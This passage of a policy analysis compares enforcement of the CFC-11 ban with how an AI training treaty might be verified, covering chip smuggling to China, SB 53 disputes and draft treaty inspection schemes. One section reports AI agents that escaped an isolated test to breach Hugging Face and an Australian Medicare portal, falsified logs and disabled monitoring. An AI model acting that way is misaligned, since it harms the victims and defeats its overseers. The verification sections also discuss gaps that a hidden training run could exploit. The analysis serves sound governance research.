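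Several companies knew that CFC-11 was illegal but said it was cheaper and made better foam. One representative, quoted in Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”*, said that HCFC-141b, the legal alternative, cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) more per tonne. Fines ranged from 5,000 to 1 million yuan, and the authorities could also confiscate goods. At that price difference, a factory using CFC-11 would save enough on five tonnes to cover the smallest fine. One factory kept a stock of the legal chemical "just for show" when inspectors came.

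Some sellers had reason to exaggerate how common CFC-11 use was, to make their own product look normal. EIA also chose firms it could find online, so its figure of 18 out of 21 firms cannot represent the whole industry. Still, the firms were admitting to an offence, and independent laboratories later found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies that EIA had investigated.

The interviews are also the only evidence here about what officials knew. One company representative said that local environmental officers telephoned him before municipal inspections and told him to shut the factory. If so, the local officers were helping to hide the breach from another part of the Chinese state. Their conduct would count as China's under the rules of attribution, but it would not show that anyone in Beijing knew. Other factories seem to have had no contact with inspectors. "Nobody came to check what we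 were using, so we thought it was OK," a refrigerator maker told the New York Times, as Cooling Post reported.

### Inspections and the fall in emissions

China began a national inspection campaign in 2018. A spokesman for the environment ministry, quoted in VASA's *Crackdown on illegal CFCs*, said that officials had investigated 1,172 companies and penalised ten whose samples contained CFC-11. They had also closed two illegal production sites and recovered almost 30 tons of the gas and about 180 tonnes of raw materials. The plastics industry's association asked companies to boycott illegal blowing agents, according to EIA.

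The inspectors found CFC-11 at under 1% of companies, whereas 86% of the companies EIA reached had admitted using it. The two groups of companies were different, and many users may have switched after the publicity. Local officers may also have kept warning factories. The ministry's figures alone were not enough to determine which explanation was right.

According to HVACR News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, the ministry rejected Rigby and colleagues' findings in 2019 but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties. Foreign governments could tell from atmospheric measurements whether these steps were working, even if Beijing admitted nothing.

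*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reports that two independent measurement networks recorded a faster fall in CFC-11 concentrations. Global emissions dropped by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes, or 26 ± 9%, between 2018 and 2019. A second team again used measurements from the Korean and Japanese stations and found a large fall in emissions from eastern China.

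| Thousand tonnes of CFC-11 a year | World | Eastern China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average emissions, 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Rise to the mid-2010s | 13 ± 7 | 7 ± 3 |
| Emissions in 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |
| Fall from the mid-2010s to 2019 | 17 ± 7 | 10 ± 3 |

The figure for eastern China's rise is the 2019 estimate, so that column does not add up exactly. The world totals have wide margins of error mainly because nobody knows exactly how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere, but that error is similar in every year, so it affects the changes less. Eastern China accounts for about 59% of the global fall, close to its share of the rise.

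The fall was complete before the end of 2019, so the pandemic did not cause it. Montzka and colleagues credit stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere. But some of the improvement may have begun before the world knew of the problem. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, from which manufacturers make CFC-11, fell one to two years before its CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017–2018. A factory owner in Shandong also said in 2018 that he had learned the previous year that CFC-11 harmed the atmosphere, according to BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories*.

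### How much, and by whom

Nobody knows how much CFC-11 the illegal plants made, because most of it probably went into foam that still holds it. Industry estimates suggest that producers lose 4 to 10% of the gas they make and that foam makers release 17 to 50% of what they use. If a plant makes 100 tonnes and loses 5, and its customers release 30% of the other 95, about 34 tonnes reach the air. The other 66 stay in foam in walls and refrigerators and leak out over decades.

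Montzka and colleagues estimated from emissions that unreported production averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. EIA's estimate is roughly 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. The 30 tons that Chinese officials recovered equalled only about 0.1% of one year's output, even at the lowest estimate of 25,000 tonnes. Most of the illegal production therefore either stopped before inspectors arrived or escaped detection.

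The published air studies do not identify any producer. One of EIA's contacts spoke of unlicensed plants hidden in Inner Mongolia, and another said that producers kept moving to avoid inspections, but the evidence does not show who owned these plants or whether any senior official protected them. China's report of no production was false, but the ministry that submitted it may have believed it.

Later measurements confirmed that emissions stayed lower through 2020 and into early 2021, according to EIA's *Chemical Nightmare SPREADS*. In 2021, the treaty's members agreed to address gaps in the monitoring network. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April 2026 study of a different weakness, the treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that companies use as raw materials. Reported use of these chemicals rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, compared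 with the 0.5% that negotiators had assumed. At current rates, these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

In September 2026 a Chinese vice minister said that the country had phased out about 720,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances since joining the Protocol. Xinhua's report on his speech, *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026), does not mention CFC-11.

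### Whether AI training leaves a similar trace

CFC-11 was unusually easy to detect from abroad. Factories could not avoid releasing some of it, and the wind carried it across borders, so other countries could measure it without China's permission. Legal production was also close to zero, so scientists could calculate how much CFC-11 the air should contain and treat any excess as suspicious. Without that baseline, they could have inferred little from the slower decline in its concentration after 2012.

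AI training also unavoidably leaves a physical trace, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A thousand H100 chips, enough for a forbidden run, would draw about 0.7 megawatts at full power, before counting cooling and other equipment. But data centres that answer customers' questions also draw power and give off heat. Lawful computing is growing quickly, so nobody could calculate a country's expected electricity use closely enough to notice an extra megawatt.

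Heat from a training run also disperses within hours, but CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, so Montzka and colleagues could identify in 2018 an increase in emissions that had begun about five years earlier. The physical evidence of a training run usually stays inside the country under suspicion. Satellites might spot a very large site, though probably not one with a thousand chips. Some proposals would have inspectors check the chips.

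The stations in Hawaii, South Korea and Japan were outside China's control, but the electricity meters that could reveal a training run belong to companies that a government can order to hand over data or keep it secret. The physical trace of a training run is therefore much more useful to a government looking for a disobedient laboratory than to its treaty partners, who would have to trust that government to look and to report what it found.

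Even for CFC-11, the instruments detected the combined emissions of many firms over several years. The estimate for eastern China had a margin of error of 3,000 tonnes a year, so one small factory could have cheated unnoticed. That hardly mattered for the ozone layer, which responds to total emissions, but an AI treaty could fail because of one training run by one laboratory.

Enforcement was also easier because complying cost foam makers little. They could switch to a legal chemical for about $150 more per tonne. A laboratory under a training cap might have no legal way to build an equally capable model, so it would probably resist much harder. Smaller models could be good enough for some commercial uses, but probably not for a company trying to overtake its rivals.

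The Chinese government also had little to gain from illegal foam. It could close the plants without weakening its army or a leading industry, and closing them protected its standing in a treaty it often cites with pride. A government that expected to use a forbidden AI model would have more reason to accept a laboratory's denials, as the Australian government accepted AWB's. The CFC-11 case would be a closer comparison if the leaders feared the model, because they would then have their own reason to find the laboratory.

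The ozone treaty could also tolerate slow detection. Montzka and colleagues expect the unreported production to add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere if emissions stay down. If parties to an AI treaty discovered a banned training run five years late, the developers would already have copied and used the model.

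## The record with AI so far

No AI treaty exists, so the record with AI contains no treaty violations. In 2025 and 2026, people or programs allegedly broke other rules: American export controls, a Californian safety law, companies' own safety plans, and a company's instructions to its own software. The record comes from prosecutors, journalists, researchers and the companies themselves, because no foreign instrument can measure forbidden AI work as the stations in South Korea and Japan measured CFC-11.

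Breaches of American chip export controls can show whether firms obey rules that cost them money and how long a government or head office takes to notice a breach, but not how a government treats its own firms after promising other states to restrain them. China never agreed to the controls, so it breaks no promise when banned chips cross its border. The United States wants to keep those chips from a rival, so it has a stronger motive to enforce the controls than it might have to enforce a treaty against an American laboratory whose model it hoped to use.

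### How many chips reached China

The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since August 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that chips with the computing capacity of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing capacity. Even the low end of that range would be enough for 290 clusters of a thousand H100s, each able to carry out the hypothetical forbidden run.

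Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. The first starts with the chips that indictments and press investigations reported as having left the legitimate supply chain, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI lowered this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each might sell in a year. Both inputs are very uncertain. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The median estimate was about 530,000 by the first method and 700,000 by the second.

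Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling depends mostly on how much goes undetected. It assumed that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of the smuggled chips, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. If they had found 200,000 chips, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%. The assumption rests partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be easier or harder to detect than chip smuggling.

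Two cases make up about 89% of the alleged total, one involving servers made by the American company Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia catalogued equipment containing about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Megaspeed figure is the difference, about 50,000. Those processors could be in China, but some could also be in storage or in a building that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI ties only one figure in the list, 1,776 chips, to a plea deal.

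Earlier estimates are similar, but they are not independent. Analysts at CNAS, a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS, 2025). The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the analysts called the data patchy and probably unreliable. They estimated 140,000 chips for the whole of 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk based his own figure on theirs, and Epoch AI used their method to estimate resale.

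China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but two countries' trade figures can also differ because of goods in transit or different ways of valuing them.

### What prosecutors allege about company staff

The US Justice Department has brought roughly six chip-smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. In 2025, federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that allegedly disguised $160 million worth of chips bound for Hong Kong and China.

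The largest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, who was also a senior vice president and board member, along with a general manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say it sent large numbers of them on to China without a licence, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025. The defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

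Prosecutors also accuse the defendants of deceiving the manufacturer's own compliance team with false documents and thousands of non-working replicas. Some of the replicas were allegedly on display again when the US Commerce Department inspected. If this is true, a member of the company's board deceived both its compliance team and the government's inspectors.

Converge Digest reported that the manufacturer, Supermicro, replied that it was not a defendant and that the alleged conduct broke its policies. Supermicro put the two employees on leave, ended its relationship with the broker and said it was cooperating with investigators. Its account is consistent with the indictment, but the indictment does not establish what other managers suspected. Prosecutors charge people they think they can prove a case against, and a company that sold $2.5 billion of servers to one customer had a commercial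 reason not to question the orders too closely.

A Taiwanese case concerns lower-level staff. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people with smuggling 74 servers worth nearly $40 million to China. One of the nine worked for Nvidia, and prosecutors accused the group of also working with Supermicro staff, according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation republished in The Business Times. Nvidia requires buyers of its most powerful servers to declare where they will use them and to accept inspections. But GZERO Media reports that the companies often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have a reason to approve a sale, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. Such checks may not meet the audit model's assumption that auditors try to find violations.

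Within two weeks of the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors charged three more people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. In the trade magazine CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said that the buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it, and that this proved its process worked. The process may well have worked in this case, but a refused order does not show how many others got through.

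### What Nvidia's managers knew

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after the disclosure of his affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him before the end of the month. The affair raised the question of whether he knew about the smuggling, since it bears on what he could have learned about Megaspeed and when. American intelligence officials have determined that Alice Huang gave information to Chinese intelligence officers, according to the New York Times investigation. Jensen Huang told senators that he did not believe she was a Chinese asset.

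US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked on television on 22 November whether responsibility lay at the lower, middle or top levels of Nvidia. Senator Tim Scott opened the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December by promising to find out "who knew what and when they knew it" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that the company's chips had reached China illegally, but said that this happened far down the supply chain and that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its technology (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). He said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", although Singaporean police had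 already arrested three men over shipments that may have gone on to China.

Huang said he became aware of a federal investigation into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list at least five months later, in the summer of 2025, after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. Shipping records reviewed by the New York Times show that more than $800 million worth of equipment containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed in the eight months after the listing.

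Those shipments do not prove that Nvidia's managers ignored their list. Nvidia sells many of its chips to computer makers, which sell servers containing them, so a customer on the list might still buy from one of those makers. The managers could have prevented such sales by telling the makers whom to refuse.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified to two House committees in private the day before the Senate hearing. Lawmakers said that he had contradicted Jensen Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The only difference they described in detail was that Teter said Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job at Nvidia, which Jensen Huang had not mentioned to them. As in the hearings on the CIA's toxin, two senior people gave different accounts under questioning, but this time investigators can compare the accounts with emails and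 sales records while both witnesses are available.

Representative Brian Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness". The best evidence for this charge is the small size of Nvidia's export compliance team, which has about three dozen of the company's 42,000 employees. Since 2022 Nvidia has spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding that team, according to the New York Times. One technology analyst told the paper that Nvidia had made its best efforts in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient" and that regulators should say exactly what they want. Nvidia has since promised to hire a chief compliance officer and to require some foreign data centres to verify where its chips are. The public evidence of weak checks and slow reactions is much stronger than the evidence of an order from the top.

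### What Beijing did about the smuggled chips

None of this evidence shows that China's leaders ordered the smuggling. American officials describe a link to Chinese intelligence that concerns information, but nobody has published evidence that intelligence officers directed Megaspeed's purchases.

The evidence that Beijing tolerates the trade is stronger. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 of them for $1.7 million, according to C4ADS (2026), an American research group that worked partly from Chinese government records. That many chips are of little use for training a large model, but the buyers evidently saw no need to hide the purchases. Chinese customs also recorded the $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, though its staff may not have known which chips were inside.

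After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. China's failure to stop the smuggling of stronger chips therefore looks like a choice, although smugglers are harder to stop than licensed importers. The smuggling resembles a violation that a government tolerates, except that it breaks another country's law. China closed down its illegal CFC-11 producers when a treaty required it and the gas was worth little to the state. An AI treaty would also require China to stop chip smuggling, but the chips would be just as useful to it as before, and they may supply a third of its AI computing.

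Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use it to get around them, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Singaporean police questioned Alice Huang in 2025 together with an American official. They lacked enough evidence to charge her, so they released her and barred her from returning. Singapore is now investigating Megaspeed for alleged false declarations, which are an offence under Singaporean law. A treaty partner without a matching rule on chips could use its ordinary fraud and customs laws in the same way.

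The American government has not acted as one decision-maker either. The Commerce Department approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although the Pentagon had linked some of the buyers to the Chinese military. Until mid-November 2026, export law also limited where a chip went but not who used it. A customer in Shenzhen could legally log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia, as an investor explained in The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. New rules then required foreign data centres to identify any customers in China. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave out this rented computing, and a treaty inspector who counted only the chips inside China would miss it too.

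### Safety plans that companies wrote themselves

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Because developers write their own plans, the law turned voluntary promises into legal duties without setting a common standard.

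The first public accusation came within six weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classed as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had not applied the special safeguards its own plan required for such a model. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, but conceded that the plan's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, but had no definitive test for it and relied on substitutes.

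OpenAI had therefore written the rule, interpreted it and measured whether it applied. Chayes and Chayes describe disputes like this one over unclear language, and OpenAI may have read its own plan in good faith. A lawyer at Encode, another campaign group, found the documents unambiguous. If OpenAI thought its plan was unclear, it could have amended the text before the release.

The second set of allegations is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new plan, the Frontier Governance Framework, which commits it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories. One category is loss of control, the danger that an AI system escapes human direction. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no tiers for its releases in June, July and September, including GPT-6 Astra, its most capable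 public model. The Midas Project counts at least three breaches. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and pointed to its assessments under an older internal plan, but the Midas Project says that plan has no category for loss of control.

Outsiders can check OpenAI's published reports for a tier, but they cannot easily tell whether engineers applied a safeguard inside the company, which is the subject of the first allegation. Both allegations remain unproven. A representative of California's attorney general said in February that the office would enforce the law but could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. For at least seven months, outsiders could not have told whether the state was investigating OpenAI under SB 53, had cleared it or had taken no interest.

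### An American ban on a supplier

The best-known dispute over an agency's use of AI concerns President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 that federal agencies stop using technology from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hours after the order, American forces attacked Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Engadget's *The US reportedly used Anthropic's AI for its attack on Iran*.

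The order gave the Pentagon six months to phase out technology already built into military systems, according to PBS, the American public broadcaster. The reported use fell within this permitted transition, so it did not defy the order.

A later article, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), cited two unnamed sources in April who said that the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos Preview. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). The Pentagon was then calling Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and a period for phasing out old tools does not obviously cover a new one. But three days earlier, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*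 (2026) had reported that the White House itself was discussing the model's use in government. The evidence does not establish disobedience, and the talks suggest that an agency using the model would have been acting much as the president's staff wished.

### Companies that did not know what their agents had done

In two cases from the summer of 2026, a company did not know at first that its own software had broken into somebody else's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test that was supposed to keep them isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July and announced this the next day. OpenAI traced the attack to the agents in a technical report published in August.

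The other case took longer to come to light. One of OpenAI's agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the start of the breach until OpenAI traced it to its agents | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| From then until OpenAI told the public or the government | 1 day | 10 to 40 days |
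| Total | 10 days | 84 days |

The ranges for Medicare cover any date of discovery in August. If Australian officials had asked OpenAI in early July whether its agents had entered a government system, its managers could truthfully have said they knew of no such case. OpenAI had help discovering the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had noticed it and published its findings. In both cases, the delay before OpenAI knew was longer than any delay it could have caused by keeping quiet.

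Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April. Anthropic made this public on 30 July, three to four months after the earliest breach.

An agent that started a forbidden training run might go unnoticed in the same way, since the run would have no victim to report it. But the run would need a great deal of computing, and a finance department that checked its bills for rented chips every month might notice a large run before the security staff did. A run on chips the company already owned would not appear on those bills.

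A company's records may also be incomplete. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reported. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An investigator who found no alert in the files could not tell whether nothing had happened, a manager had deleted the alert, or an agent had suppressed it.

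State governments have focused on how carefully OpenAI ran its tests. In August, attorneys general from 15 states wrote to the company. Their letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), quotes press reports that somebody had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several tests at once. In late September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI for information (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

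Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 126 days after the attack ended. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI had chosen to test models in a flawed environment though it knew they were dangerous. OpenAI had described the attack as a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". In response to the suit, its spokesman said that every major laboratory had identified the same problem, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

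Both accounts could be true, since the people who set up the test may have been careless even if nobody told the agents to attack. Boutin's approach to attribution, which looks for the people who deployed a system and set its limits, leads to the same question as Bonta's suit. Bonta's claims rest on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. According to The Next Web, the attack did not trigger the disclosure and enforcement rules of SB 53, so OpenAI revealed its part without being required to by that law. Prosecutors in a country without a suitable general law might have had no case to bring.

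### How far to trust the sources

A company's report deserves most weight when the company admits something damaging that outsiders had not yet proved, as OpenAI did in its notice to the Australian government. Huang's admission to the Senate deserves some weight for the same reason, although several indictments had already made a denial difficult. A report that a company has found nothing is much weaker evidence, as Huang's statement of 2025 turned out to be, because the company may not have looked very hard. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose would also be misleading, because a laboratory that investigates thoroughly and publishes everything will seem worse than one that does neither.

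Independent investigators can make a company's account of an incident more reliable if the company gives them access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the Hugging Face attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. OpenAI had a reason to cooperate because the attack was already public. A government that wanted independent investigations of incidents nobody outside the company had noticed would probably have to require them by law.

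Indictments are more specific than company statements. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors cite encrypted messages and surveillance camera recordings. But prosecutors describe the evidence before the defence has answered it, and they don't have to explain what other managers knew. A guilty plea or a conviction would deserve much more weight. California's suit against OpenAI deserves somewhat less weight than the criminal cases for now, because it rests partly on inferences from what OpenAI published. It could become more informative if the court obtains the company's internal messages from before the July test.

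Press investigations can cover people whom prosecutors have not charged. The New York Times used court filings, company documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, most of whom spoke anonymously. It obtained a travel schedule that listed meetings between Jensen Huang and Megaspeed in July 2025, but said it did not know whether the meetings took place. The Times report is more useful than the Axios report on the National Security Agency, which relies on two people whose positions and motives are unknown.

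These sources also repeat one another. The attorneys general quoted newspapers in their letter to OpenAI, and Epoch AI built its smuggling estimate from indictments and press reports, so neither the letter nor the estimate can confirm its own sources. The mismatch between the Chinese and Malaysian customs figures does not have this problem, because officials in each country recorded their figures for their own purposes.

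## Draft treaties and verification proposals tested against unsanctioned violations

No country has put any of the draft AI treaties into practice, so they can only be tested against a disobedient army or laboratory through hypothetical cases. Suppose a private laboratory under contract to the army trains a model in a military data centre that holds 10,000 H100 chips. It uses 2,000 of them for just under seven weeks, enough for 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. The colonel in charge of the site approved the run. The defence minister has heard a rumour about it but has not asked, and nobody has told the president.

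The country has probably broken the treaty, since an officer approved the run and the army supplied the computers. The other parties would still need to know whether the president is involved. To find out, they would need someone to notice the run, a way for the news to reach them or the president, and evidence of who approved it.

### What the draft treaty requires

Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* bars each government from carrying out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires it to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. The limit for post-training, which is further training of an existing model, is 10²³ FLOP.

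In the draft, "any entity" covers both the laboratory and the army, but "permit" is less clear. A government might permit only what it knows about, in which case the president's ignorance of a run in a commercial data centre would be a defence, or it might permit everything it fails to stop. Article I supports the stricter reading because it obliges governments to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence. Article II presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits has that aim, so the other parties would not have to prove what the laboratory or the president intended.

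A government that discovers an oversized run must report it to the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), which the draft would create, and halt the run if it is still going. The draft sets no deadline for reporting, although it gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's complaint. It also does not specify whose knowledge counts as the government's. If the colonel's knowledge counts, the country has been violating the duty to report since the first day, even if the president learns of the run in week six and reports it that afternoon. If only the president's knowledge counts, his ministers have a reason to keep him uninformed. The draft could avoid both problems by naming one office, requiring every official to inform it within a few days, and setting a deadline for reporting abroad that starts when that office learns of the run.

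The draft also does not deal specifically with a government that discovers a training run and conceals it. Concealment would break the duty to report, and the ISIA's Executive Council could respond by requiring more monitoring, taking chips away, calling for sanctions or recommending "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. But it could take the same steps against a government that reported the run promptly. Article IV also does not require anyone to delete a model whose training has already finished.

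Protective Actions may be directed at "a State or other actor", so other countries could sabotage the data centre without deciding whether the president was involved. They would have to stop once the ISIA certified that the forbidden work had ended. A president could therefore protect his country by shutting down the run, whether or not he had known about it. This rule is reasonable if the model is dangerous, because the danger does not depend on who ordered the run. But a president who does not know about the work at the base might mistake a strike on it for the start of a war.

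### Who would notice the run

The draft has no exemption for armies, so the government would have to declare the data centre. The ISIA could station inspectors there, install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared computations on its own machines. But it may vary its checks according to a site's "sensitivity as relevant to national security", and a defence ministry would surely ask for lighter ones. If the checks were thorough, the inspectors would notice the run and the president would learn about it from the ISIA.

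If the colonel had kept the site off the government's register of chips, nobody would be inspecting it. But governments have to update the register every 90 days, so somebody would have had to supply false figures repeatedly, and investigators could trace those figures from office to office. The trail would be more useful if the treaty required the head of government to sign the register. A signature would not prove that he knew the register was false, but it would give him a reason to ask how his officials had checked it.

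Article IX of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would require every country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers and penalises those who do forbidden research. The ISIA could interview researchers, track their employment and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This monitoring might prompt an inquiry if thirty engineers stopped publishing and moved to a garrison town. But the article covers only restricted research, and a large training run using familiar methods might involve none. Its penalties apply to "researchers and organizations", and it does not mention the officers who give the orders, so engineers who believed they had a lawful army contract could be prosecuted while the colonel who ordered the work was not.

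*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations and sorts them by whose cooperation they require. Five can be used without the suspected country's cooperation: satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need its permission. Tracking the location of chips, or having chips report forbidden uses, requires an agreement with the countries that make them.

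Most verification methods that need no permission are better at finding a secret data centre than at detecting misuse of a known one. The army bought its chips openly and the building was already hot when the run began, so neither the purchases nor the heat would necessarily reveal the run. Inspections of AI developers could also miss it, because a state or company can evade them by doing the work in an organisation that has not registered as a developer, such as an army unit.

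Chips that report forbidden uses would be the most promising of these methods, because they do not depend on anyone being brave enough to report a violation. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent Nvidia graphics cards that could detect when somebody was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Wasil and colleagues do not settle who would receive the chips' reports. If a report went only to the defence ministry, the people hiding the run might be the only ones to see it. If it went to the ISIA and the president's office at the same time, the ministry could not keep it from the president, and he could not later claim that nobody had told his office.

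According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a national regulator and an international inspectorate need very different things from controls built into chips. A president who distrusts his army can send engineers to open the servers, but the inspectorate must consider that the whole state may have helped tamper with them.

| Tool | Help needed from the host government | Who would hear of the run first | Evidence of who knew |
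| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images, customs and financial records | None | Foreign governments | Almost none |
| Intercepted messages | None | Foreign intelligence agencies | Possibly the best, but hard to publish |
| Cameras, sensors and network monitors | Access to the site | Inspectors | Which operators were working |
| Reports from the chips | Chips with the feature intact | Whoever the treaty names | When the recipient learned of it |
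| Staff interviews | Permission to question staff | Interviewers | Who gave the staff their orders, if the treaty allows the question |
| Protected reporting by staff | Safety from reprisals, though some people report without it | The ISIA, a foreign government or a national agency | What the person saw and heard |
| Ministry files | Full cooperation | The president's own investigators | The chain of approval |

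### Six layers and a calculation

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification and hope each could detect violations by itself. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies. In their framework a "Prover", which can be a company or a government, tries to convince a "Verifier" that it has obeyed the rules. The president in this case has both roles, since he should be checking the army while vouching for it to other countries.

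The technical layers might miss this run because it is small. Baker and colleagues designed them for thousands of chips running for several months, so 2,000 chips running for seven weeks is at the bottom of that range or just below it. They warn that small uses can fall within the sensors' margin of error.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips do and proves that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The military data centre's 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and the forbidden run would use about 2.2 million of them, or 2.6%. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 97% of the year's chip-hours to rule out such a run. If the army could keep 5% secret, it would have enough for almost two.

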